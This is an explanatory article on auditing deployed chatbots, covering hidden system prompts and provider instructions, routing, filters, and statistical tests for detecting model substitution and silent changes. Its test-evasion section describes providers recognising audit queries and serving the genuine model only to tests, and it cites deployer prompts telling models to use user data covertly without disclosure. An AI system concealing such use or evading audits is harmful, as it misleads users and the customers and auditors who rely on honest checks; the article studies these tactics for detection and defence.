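# Who can audit what in a deployed chatbot: users, deploying organisations and model providers

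## Who sees what when a chatbot answers

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Airlines, banks and shops offer such chatbots to the public, often using a model that another company owns and runs. They pay for access to the model, and their software sends each request to that company over the internet.

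Three parties are therefore involved in an answer. The *user* types to the chatbot and sees only its replies and settings. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the chatbot in front of users. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and answers requests sent to it through an application programming interface (API), whether or not it trained the model. Model companies use their own names for these roles, and the law has its own definitions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, calls deployers "operators". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent for OpenAI's models, calls them "developers".

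In a consumer app such as ChatGPT, the deployer and the provider are the same company. But ChatGPT also lets third parties build "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot with the builder's own instructions.

Users have only a vague idea of which companies are involved when a chatbot answers. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 21 people through a hotel booking with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT, and asked them to draw where their data went. The drawings and interviews showed that participants understood the chatbot's role in four different ways; in one, it simply represented its parent company. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT passed the booking to an extension from the travel company Expedia. Participants nonetheless had a simpler picture of the ChatGPT arrangement and trusted it more. Twenty-one interviews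 are too few to tell how common each understanding is, but they suggest that users can have more trust in an arrangement where more companies handle their data.

### One question to an airline

A passenger, for example, asks an airline's assistant whether she can claim a refund for a flight she has already taken. The airline rents the model and has written the assistant's instructions. Mistakes on such questions have had legal consequences. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the hidden instructions in commercial AI products, mentions a customer service chatbot that invented a refund policy. A tribunal held that the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

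The passenger's message goes first to the airline's software, which can pass it on unchanged, shorten it, or add text around it. The software also sends the earlier turns of the conversation, and the airline can change these too, because OpenAI lets developers submit any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never produced. The provider therefore receives the conversation as the airline presents it, and the request need not show whether there is a human passenger. OpenAI's software also shortens ChatGPT conversations that are too long for the model to process, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice.

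The airline places a *system prompt* before the passenger's question, a set of standing instructions that the passenger normally cannot see. It might tell the model to answer only from the published fare rules and never to promise compensation. Deployers have some good reasons to keep this text private, such as making the chatbot harder to manipulate. But the secrecy also hides bad instructions. Lin and colleagues reviewed 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products and judged that roughly 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against the user.

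The airline may be unable to see a layer of instructions above its own. OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages that take precedence over the developer's, and it acknowledges that developers may not know what these messages contain or even that they exist. These additions can be mundane. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, active in February 2026, concerned a date that OpenAI was inserting into the prompt, which interfered with developers' tests. A deployer therefore cannot tell from its own records alone exactly what text the model received.

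The airline's software may also add search results and memory to the request, such as the passenger's booking, a page of fare rules, or notes from an earlier chat. The passenger sees at most a link to a source. In one of the prompts that Lin and colleagues collected, the developer told the model to work the user's information into its replies subtly and never to disclose that it was using that information. Asking the chatbot what it remembers does not establish what was added. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, points out that the prompt and the model's training shape a chatbot's description of itself before any memory is added. It proposes checking the runtime records, which show whether the memory software actually ran.

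The request also specifies a model, but only the provider can directly observe which model computes the answer, because it may hold several versions and send some questions to a cheaper one. This practice is called *routing*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent examination of the leading AI companies, lists routing rules among the information that a company would have to open to its auditors. Deployers can route too. If the airline's software chooses between models from two providers, the passenger sees neither the airline's choice of provider nor that provider's choice of model.

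Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. OpenAI withholds this text from users and developers, though it sometimes shows a summary. It cites competition and the possibility that the reasoning may contain material its policies would not allow in an answer. Competition has nothing to do with the user's safety, so a better-behaved model would not by itself lead OpenAI to show the full text.

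Filters can act on both the passenger's message and the chatbot's reply. The provider may run one that blocks dangerous requests, and the airline may run another that removes competitors' names. A refusal may come from the model, the airline's instructions or either company's filter, and these can look identical to the passenger. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that someone who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot study a filter separately from the rest of the system.

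Finally, the reply passes back through the airline's software, which can edit it before display. Both companies may keep logs. The airline can record what it sent, what came back and what it showed the passenger, while the provider can record everything its servers handled. Companies learn how much a log needs to hold only when something goes wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) works through the case of a bank that adapts a provider's model to answer mortgage questions, with approval from its risk committee. After an incident, the bank's reviewers want to know whether the model kept to its intended scope and whether staff followed the deployment controls. A chat transcript might help them answer the question about scope, but to check the controls they need the approvals and a record of which version went live.

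All the wrapping around the model (instructions, routing, memory, search, filters, default settings) makes up the *product layer*. OpenAI draws the same line in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it says that the Spec covers the model and leaves out much of the system that users meet, such as memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. For a chatbot on a rented model, the division of sight and control looks roughly like this:

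| Layer | User | Deployer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Writes it | Sees it; can edit it before sending | Sees the version the deployer sends |
| Deployer's system prompt | Usually cannot see it | Writes it | Sees it |
| Provider's added instructions | Cannot see them | May not know they exist | Writes them |
| Memory and search results | Sees a source link or a memory setting at most | Sees and controls what its own software fetches | Sees what reaches the model; controls its own tools |
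| Choice of model | Sees a label at most | Names a model in the request | Decides which model runs |
| Hidden reasoning | Sees a summary at most | Often sees a summary at most | Sees all of it |
| Filters | Sees only their effects | Sets its own; sees the effects of the provider's | Sets its own; cannot see the deployer's |
| Reply | Sees the final version | Sees the model's output; can edit it | Sees the output, not the user's screen |
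| Logs | Can save the visible chat | Can record its own traffic and the final display | Can record all that its servers handle |

No column here is complete. Even the provider, which sees the most, cannot tell what the airline did to the reply after delivery. In a consumer app, the two right-hand columns merge, so one company sees every layer while the user still sees only the two ends. The columns also merge when a deployer downloads a published model and runs it on its own machines. The deployer then becomes the provider and can see the hidden reasoning and which model was used.

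### Audits, monitoring and settings

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an *audit* as the systematic evaluation of a system, often to determine whether it meets criteria fixed in advance. They distinguish between internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists or charities, whom it does not hire. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the term more narrowly. It requires a qualified party to examine an organisation's records and claims as well as its technology, and for AI companies it also requires deep access to non-public information. It calls anything less an assessment. The broader definition suits a chatbot better, because a passenger who sends a planned series of questions and checks the answers against the fare rules is doing the same kind of work as a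 professional auditor, with much less information.

*Monitoring* is continuous, whereas an audit sets out to answer a particular question and then ends. The provider usually does the monitoring because the traffic passes through its servers, and it can catch misuse by users as well as faults in the model. Monitoring and auditing depend on each other. An audit finding describes the system as it was during the test, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the purpose of monitoring as detecting changes that might invalidate an earlier finding.

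*User controls*, such as a setting that turns memory off, an opt-out from training, or a box for custom instructions, let a person request something but give no evidence that the request took effect. Checking that is a small audit in itself. An ignored setting is not always a fault. OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls a chain of command, with its own fixed rules at the top, followed by system messages, developers and then users. If a passenger asks for answers in French and the airline has required English, the model should follow the airline. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition on 29 October 2026, which kept the parties in the same order. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the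 work subject to both. These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI says that its models in service do not yet fully match the Spec, so a tester can use it as a standard to test against but should not treat it as evidence of how the models behave.

### Kinds of access

The easiest check is an *outside test*, in which the tester only sends inputs and reads outputs, which researchers call black-box access. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car. An auditor who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can also inspect every component. How far outside tests are enough on their own is disputed.

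How much of a chatbot someone can test from outside depends on their access. The passenger can test only the whole product. The airline's engineers can send the same question straight to the API with and without the system prompt and compare the answers. If the invented refund policy disappears when they remove the prompt, the prompt is a likely source of the error. The airline can't test the bare model, because the provider's own additions stay in place.

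Some services return *log probabilities*, the model's scores for the tokens it could have written next. Suppose that after "Refunds after travel are" the model gives "not" a probability of 0.62 and "available" a probability of 0.30. The passenger sees only one word, which the software picks at random in those proportions. A tester who sees only the replies would need about 360 of them to estimate the 0.62 to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. With log probabilities, a single request returns the figure as its natural logarithm, about −0.48. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list lower variance among the benefits of this access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They also note that a provider might hesitate to grant it because the scores can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture.

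A *reference copy* is a trusted copy of the model that the provider claims to run. If the model's weights are published, anyone with enough hardware can make one and compare its replies with the service's. For a closed model, testers have only weaker comparisons, such as with the service's earlier replies or with the same model from another seller. Many of the stronger tests of a provider's honesty need a reference copy, so they work best on models with published weights, which the public already knows most about.

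*Inside access* means access to anything the companies hold, such as weights, logs and internal documents, and to their staff. It is broader than what Casper and colleagues call "white-box" access, which is full access to the system itself. They classify access to documentation, training data and the company's own test results separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists sources ranging from system prompts and system logs to employee interviews and board minutes. A deployer has inside access to its own product layer but typically not to the model.

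### How many tries it takes

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so most findings from an outside test are statistical, but a single bad reply is enough to prove that a fault exists. If an airline's assistant invents a refund policy once and the tester saves the exchange, that record disproves any claim by the airline that this never happens, however many good replies follow.

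A screenshot of one bad reply shows that the fault occurred, but not how common it is. If a tester asked the question 20 times and got one bad answer, the obvious estimate of the fault rate would be 5%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 25%.

The opposite problem is a fault that does not show up. Let a fault occur in 1% of replies. The chance that one reply is clean is 0.99, and the chance that *n* independent replies are all clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the tester needs that product to fall to 5% or less:

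0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

It takes 299 tries to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in one reply out of a hundred. Twenty tries would catch it only 18% of the time, and a hundred about 63%. For a fault in one reply out of a thousand, the requirement rises to 2,995. Dividing three by the fault rate gives the approximate number of tries needed.

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, so each should begin in a new conversation with memory off to keep earlier answers from affecting later ones. The 1% also applies only to the set of questions the tester draws from. If the assistant goes wrong only on refunds after a death in the family, 299 questions about baggage won't reveal the problem, even if each is asked in a new conversation. The tester may also be unable to make 299 tries. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on the number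 of requests to a public service can keep evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

Auditors often test whether a fault exceeds a tolerated level. The test's *false-alarm rate* is how often it flags a company that is within that level. A test can also miss a real deviation, and its *power* is how often it detects a deviation of a given size. Suppose the airline promises that at most 1% of answers about refunds are wrong, the true figure is exactly 1%, and a tester who sends 299 questions reports a violation at the first wrong answer. By the calculation above, this tester will wrongly accuse the airline 95% of the time.

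A higher threshold reduces false alarms. If the tester requires seven wrong answers out of 299 before failing the chatbot, the false-alarm rate drops to about 3%. But the higher threshold also reduces the test's power to detect excess errors. It catches an airline whose true error rate is 3% about 79% of the time, but one at 2%, twice the promised rate, only about 39% of the time, so the second airline would pass more often than not. Asking more questions would raise the power without raising the false-alarm rate, provided the tester adjusts the threshold to suit. A report that a chatbot "passed" means little unless it also states the size of the deviation that the test could have caught.

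Cen and Alur connect these choices to the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that the company complies, the auditor has to find evidence strong enough to overturn that presumption. The company then has little reason to hand over data, because the presumption stands if the evidence is weak. If the auditor presumes a violation, the company has to produce the evidence. The 299 tries can also be used under this second presumption. If the fault occurred in 1% or more of replies, 299 clean replies in a row would turn up less than 5% of the time, so a company that can show this result has fair grounds for claiming a rate below 1% on those questions. Under the first presumption, a clean result only means that the auditor failed to prove a violation.

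Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm, as Cen and Alur also point out. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is run daily on fresh replies, and the provider has changed nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is about 79%. Anyone who monitors a chatbot over time therefore has to set a stricter threshold for each day's test, or test again after the first alarm before accusing the provider.

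## Checking which model is answering

Suppose the airline pays for a named model but suspects that a cheaper one is writing some of the answers. *Substitution* means answering some or all requests with a different model from the one the customer named. It can save a lot of money. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that prices for 16 models on the marketplace OpenRouter ranged from $0.05 to $5.00 per million input tokens in March 2026.

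The best-documented suspicions concern resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and 187 academic papers that used them. The researchers then tested 24 endpoints (addresses at which a seller offers one model) at three of these services. Eleven failed a check that compares an endpoint's answers to set questions with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. A drop that large shows that the customer is not getting the official service, but it does not show why. Even a close match with another model is only probabilistic evidence of substitution, and the model behind an endpoint may change after the endpoint passes a check.

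### Names, labels and writing style

Every API reply includes a field naming the model, but the provider fills it in. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what model companies disclose after release, found no provider that documents a way for outsiders to check that the model behind its API is the one in its published evaluations. *MC-CXR* (2026), which tested models on chest X-rays, queried the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google APIs in May 2026 and received no permanent identifier for the version that answered.

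Asking the chatbot which model it is works no better. When Tian (2026) asked several current models in *Contagious Fingerprints*, a DeepSeek model replied that it was ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. A customer who trusted that answer would wrongly accuse an honest seller of substituting another model. With a system prompt of the kind a reseller might add, every substitute model gave the name of the advertised one. Even a truthful answer gives at best a family name such as Claude or GPT, so it would not reveal that a seller had saved money by switching to a smaller model in the same family.

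A more serious approach is to train a *classifier*, a program that recognises models by their wording and formatting. Tian's best classifier detected DeepSeek substituted for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 97% of the time, and Claude Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, 87% of the time. Those rates apply when the substitute writes every reply. They fall to 72% and 54% if Sonnet writes the first four replies before the substitute takes over, because a model tends to pick up the style of the text it is continuing. The reseller still keeps more than half of the saving, because each request resends the whole conversation so far, which makes the later turns cost the most. In eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn saved 52–61% of the bill.

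Compression is even harder to detect. A provider can store a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and sometimes worse but hardly changes its style. Classifiers trained to distinguish compressed versions from full ones have been right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The token counts on the bill may be better evidence of which model is answering. Models differ in how they split text into tokens, so a count that doesn't fit the claimed model is evidence against the claim. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) uses these counts in a protocol for identifying models sold without a name. The provider reports the counts and could falsify them, but in controlled trials of the protocol, forged counts conflicted with the other evidence and triggered an alarm.

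### Comparing two sets of replies

A customer with a reference copy of the claimed model can test statistically whether the service's replies come from that model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gave this test its standard form. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and the reference copy, typically 25 prompts with about ten replies to each, and compares the two sets of replies. The tester starts by assuming that both sets come from the same model, and rejects that assumption only if they differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

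Their measure of similarity is crude. It takes two replies to the same prompt, lines them up, and counts the positions at which they have the same token. The gap between the two sets is then

*D* = (average match within the reference set) + (average match within the service's set) − 2 × (average match across the sets)

Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two of the service's replies, but a reference reply and a service reply agree at only 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, replies from different sets would also agree at about 12 positions, and *D* would be near zero. To see how large *D* can get by chance, the tester pools the replies, splits them at random into two sets, recalculates *D*, and repeats this many times. If the original *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester can reject the hypothesis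 that both sets came from the same model, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compression. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies, all offering Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. It flagged 11 of them, for less than a dollar per audit. One endpoint, at the search company Perplexity, differed from Meta's weights about as much as a model from another company would. The test can't distinguish a swapped model from a compressed one or a faulty setting, so the 11 endpoints departed from the published model but may not all have been running a different one. The survey is also more than two years old, so a customer can't use it to judge what those companies offer now.

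The test assumes, in effect, that a cheating provider substitutes another model on most requests. If the provider does so on only a randomly chosen fraction *ρ* of them, the gap shrinks to *ρ*² times its full size. In the example above, substituting one reply in ten lowers the match across the sets from 12 to 11.7 and the match within the service's set to 11.46, so *D* = 12 + 11.46 − 23.4 = 0.06, a hundredth of its full size. The tester would need roughly a hundred times as many replies to detect it.

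A later method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, has the same weakness. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester collects one reply per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, scores them all with the local copy, and checks where the service's reply ranks. If the service is honest, the ranks should be spread evenly. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried adapted versions of both tests on a service that substituted 10% of its replies, using 200 requests. Both had a power of 0.00. The comparison was hard on the older tests because they also had to tolerate a wide range of honest settings, and it comes from a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, that was presenting a rival method. But the arithmetic of *ρ*² also suggests this weakness.

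### API-TAIL, step by step

The rival method, API-TAIL, looks for individual replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. It needs the model's published weights and a machine that can run them, but only text from the service.

The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one reply to each. The local copy then reads every reply and gives, at each position, the probability it would have assigned to the token that actually appears there. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Some surprise is normal, because a model often has several reasonable words to choose from. API-TAIL therefore subtracts the surprisal that the model would show on average at that position, adds up the differences over the whole reply, and divides by their standard deviation:

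*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²

Here *s* is the surprisal of the token, *H* its expected value and *σ*² its variance. In the earlier refund answer, the model gave "not" a probability of 0.62 and "available" 0.30. If a third word takes the remaining 0.08, the surprisals are 0.48, 1.20 and 2.53, and their expected value is 0.86. Choosing "not" lowers the total by 0.38, while choosing the third word raises it by 1.67. If all 30 positions in a reply offered the same three choices, the claimed model would pick the third word two or three times on average. About eight such picks would push *z* above 3.

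Honest providers also shift these scores, mainly through *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. A higher temperature makes every reply look more surprising. API-TAIL tries each temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the sum of the 200 replies' scores is closest to zero. This removes a shift that affects the whole batch, but a few replies from another model would still stand out because their odd words remain odd at any single temperature.

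The tester then counts the replies that score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester runs the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which vary in temperature, compression level, default system prompt and other settings. For each configuration, the tester simulates many honest audits and notes the count that only 5% of them exceed. The threshold is the largest of these counts. In the published tests, it was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

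Mei and colleagues tested the method on two published models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and needed two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The false-alarm rate was never above 0.069 across the 26 endpoints they classed as honest. They based that classification on the sellers' documentation and a short check of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so the false-alarm rate depends on those sellers having told the truth.

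They combined six substitute models, one of them from two sources, with short and long replies to make 16 settings. When 10% of the replies came from the substitute, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16. The exceptions all involved the same substitute, the previous release of the Qwen model. For long replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the power with 200 requests was:

| Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
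|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another company's model) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (a sibling with a different design) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (a smaller sibling) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Previous release, through an outside seller | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Previous release, on the developer's own platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Doubling the number of requests did not help in the last case. A seller could therefore answer a quarter of its traffic with an older model and almost always pass the check. The bottom two rows are for the same release, so how a seller runs a model can matter as much as which model it runs.

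### Why honest providers get accused

A legitimate setting that the tester did not anticipate can look like substitution. Some providers apply a penalty that discourages the model from repeating itself, which changes the words it chooses. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of their legitimate configurations, their test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short replies. Even with the full set of configurations, API-TAIL flagged another seller, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

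*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of system prompts by testing five models with three different system messages and changing nothing else, so any rejection was a false alarm. Model equality testing rejected 10 of the 15 combinations and the rank test rejected 8. Model equality testing rejected three of the five models even when the system message was a single blank space. Hidden additions to the prompt are also common in practice. Of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% reported token counts that did not fit the model's official format.

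The passenger therefore can't check which model is answering, because she can't give the airline's hidden system prompt to a reference copy. If she compared the assistant's replies with those of a copy without that prompt, she would probably accuse an honest provider.

Long conversations cause the same trouble. A popular kind of test asks for something random, such as a coin flip or a digit, because models have stable biases in what they pick. Tian found that these biases drift as a conversation gets longer. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations, but 7 in 77% of cases after a long conversation. A tester who compared answers from long conversations with answers from fresh ones would have falsely accused an honest seller of swapping models in every session with Gemma and in 28% of sessions with Claude Sonnet.

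Even when a test has a low false-alarm rate, a single accusation may be wrong. Suppose ten sellers in a hundred substitute another model in a way that a test catches 69% of the time, and the test flags honest sellers 6.9% of the time. It would flag about seven of the substituting sellers and six of the 90 honest ones. Testing again removes false alarms caused by chance, but an honest seller with an unusual system prompt will fail again for the same reason. Before accusing anyone, the airline should ask the seller for its settings, run the reference copy with them, and see whether the difference disappears.

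A contract can settle part of this in advance. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for testing coding services, includes the authorised ways of running the model in the seller's claim. The tester then checks whether any single one of them explains all the evidence. A seller that wants to add a system prompt can have it authorised in advance. If the seller later adds something unauthorised, it has broken the agreement, even if the model is the same.

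### Tool choices and obscure facts

Some newer tests do not rely on the wording of replies. Many models can now call *tools*, which are outside functions such as a calendar or a payment system, and training makes each model more likely to pick some tools than others that do the same job. AgentProv gives a model a simple request and several equivalent tools, such as three ways of creating a calendar entry, and records which one it picks. A full test uses 20 such situations with 50 tries each and costs less than a dollar. It distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 published models. In the experiment with altered system messages, it raised one false alarm in 15, compared with ten for model equality testing.

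AgentProv is less reliable when a seller mixes models. When a seller of GPT-4o answered half of the requests with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, AgentProv classified the service as genuine. It detected the substitution when the cheaper model answered 60%. It therefore suits a customer who suspects a complete swap and doesn't know the system prompt, whereas API-TAIL is better at detecting substitution in a small fraction of replies when the settings are ordinary.

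KBF, the method of Fang and colleagues, uses questions about moderately obscure facts, which might include the year a small railway station opened. One model consistently gives the same answer to such a question, while other models often give different ones. Famous facts don't distinguish models because most models get them right, and a model's answers about very obscure facts change each time. The tester checks only whether the service repeats the model's usual answer, so that answer doesn't have to be correct.

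The tester first has the official service generate hundreds of such items, asks it each question again under varied settings, and keeps those with a stable answer. A further round measures how often the official service still gives inconsistent answers, which was 1.3% of 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. To be cautious, the method replaces this rate with the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 4.4%, and flags a seller only if its number of mismatches would be unlikely even at that higher rate. For Sonnet, the threshold is about 16 mismatches out of 224. Two of six Sonnet resellers exceeded it, with mismatch rates of 13.4% and 43.8%.

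KBF caught all 155 substitutions where the replacement was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 trials. Those 16 trials alone can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but 58 later trials with other models and settings also produced no false alarms. In simulations that mixed the claimed model with a substitute, two rounds of questions detected the cheapest substitutes 95% of the time once they answered between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. After the initial preparation, a round of questions cost about $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested. In the field, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at six resellers, and six of the flagged endpoints were sold as Claude models. Seven resellers offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and KBF flagged five of the cheap versions but only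 one of the more expensive ones. That pattern fits substitution to save money, though the method can't establish the cause.

### Test questions that a provider can recognise

A provider that can tell tests from ordinary traffic can use the genuine model for tests and the substitute for everything else. Many tests are easy to spot, because few customers ask a chatbot to name itself or flip a coin dozens of times. Tian trained a simple classifier on common kinds of test question, and it recognised 98% of them while misclassifying only 1% of real requests as tests. If a provider used such a filter, only about 20 questions in a 1,000-question test would reach the substitute. The customer would then have to detect a substitution rate of 2%, even if every other customer got only the substitute.

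The best defence is to make the test look like normal use. The airline has an advantage because it can draw its prompts from passengers' real questions. API-TAIL and the rank test can both work with ordinary prompts, and KBF's factual questions are also harder to pick out. Tian's classifier caught none of KBF's questions before it had seen one of that kind, but 40% after a single example. Testers therefore need to keep their questions private and replace them often. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that this also works against imitation. They trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices, and the copy passed in situations it had practised but failed in new ones.

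A provider that wants to prove its honesty can make the check easier. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose identifying the model from the summaries of hidden reasoning that some services show. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor gives each model a secret set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words slightly more often. Later, the auditor counts those words in a summary and checks whether the total fits the claimed model. The tester needs no special questions that the provider could recognise. However, the method requires the provider's cooperation, and a thorough rewrite of the summary can weaken the signal. It also verifies only the summary, so if one system writes the summaries and another writes the answers, a genuine summary can accompany a substituted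 answer.

### When the weights are secret

API-TAIL needs published weights, which rules out models such as Claude and GPT. For these, a reseller's customer can compare its replies with those of the official service. Tian's own test, LINEUP, does this during a conversation. After each of the reseller's replies, the tester sends the same conversation to the official service four times and ranks the five replies by how closely they match the claimed model's style. An honest reseller's reply is equally likely to land in any of the five places, so coming last on one turn means little, but an honest reseller would come last on four turns running in only one conversation in 625.

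LINEUP detected 81% of conversations in which another model had been substituted and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine ones, after four turns with Claude Sonnet and GPT as the claimed models. The 16 extra requests cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. All the replies have to be generated at about the same time. In an earlier trial, the official replies were two to four days newer than the reseller's, and the test rejected 3 of 24 genuine conversations.

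None of this helps an airline that buys directly from the company that made the model, because the official service is both what the airline needs to check and its only reference. Comparing the service's replies with its past ones would reveal a change, but not whether the original model was genuine. If the airline compared the service with the same model from an authorised cloud company, a mismatch would not show which of the two was at fault, and a match would show only that both run the same model. If a provider had served a smaller model under the same name on every channel from the first day, none of these comparisons would detect it. Ruling that out requires inside access or proof from the hardware that runs the model.

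## Checking whether the service has changed

An airline that buys its model directly from the company that made it can still compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Providers retrain models, compress them, move them to other hardware and rewrite the instructions around them, often without telling customers. Many offer versions with a fixed date in the name, which suggests that the model will stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers have no practical way to check this.

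### A baseline and an alarm

To monitor a service, the airline chooses a few prompts and sends each one many times while it is satisfied with the service. It then sends the same prompts on a schedule and compares the new replies with these baseline replies. The airline has to keep its own system prompt, temperature and software fixed, or the monitor will detect the airline's own changes.

The airline also needs to know how much the replies normally vary. It can compare many pairs of baseline days and set the alarm threshold above nearly all the differences it finds. An hourly monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would still raise about nine false alarms a year, so it needs either a very high threshold or a rule that a difference must last several days before it counts.

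Frequently testing the quality of a service's answers is expensive. DailyBench ran standard tests on five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues estimated that asking GPT-4.1 a set of 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year. Hourly model equality testing would cost $146 a year.

### One letter an hour

Log probabilities turned out to be a much cheaper signal. Once an hour, Chauvin and colleagues' monitor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It records the scores of the most likely tokens, of which services return between 5 and 20. These scores fluctuate slightly, partly because the provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests. *Log probability tracking* therefore averages each token's score over many requests and compares the averages from two periods:

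*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average scores of token *i* in the earlier and later periods, and *n* is the number of different tokens. As in model equality testing, the tester shuffles the requests between the two periods to see how large *S* can get by chance.

The prompt "x" can reveal a change in the model that affects its answers about refunds, even though the prompt is unrelated to them. *Fine-tuning* (further training on new examples) typically alters all of a model's weights, so the scores for unrelated prompts shift too.

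To measure the sensitivity of log probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small published models. The method could detect even the mildest alteration, a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. They scored each method by how often it ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and model equality testing 0.670. Tracking GPT-4.1 with one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year. The method was less able to detect LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes the weights much less. In a small Qwen model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

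The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months, comparing each 24 hours of requests with the previous 24. They flagged a suspected change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities had changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this monitoring was far less sensitive than the laboratory test. It still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in models with published weights, and none were at OpenAI, where the researchers tracked 19 endpoints.

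It is unknown how many of these alarms were false. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Most services also do not return the scores. Of the 710 endpoints on OpenRouter that answered a request, 23% returned log probabilities when asked. Providers can make the method more expensive too. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which would raise the annual cost of an hourly check from $0.14 to about $1.70.

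### Prompts that end in a tie

A later method works on services that return only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the model's two best candidates for the first token are practically tied. If *d* is the gap between the two raw scores and *T* is the temperature, the model picks the first candidate with probability

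*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

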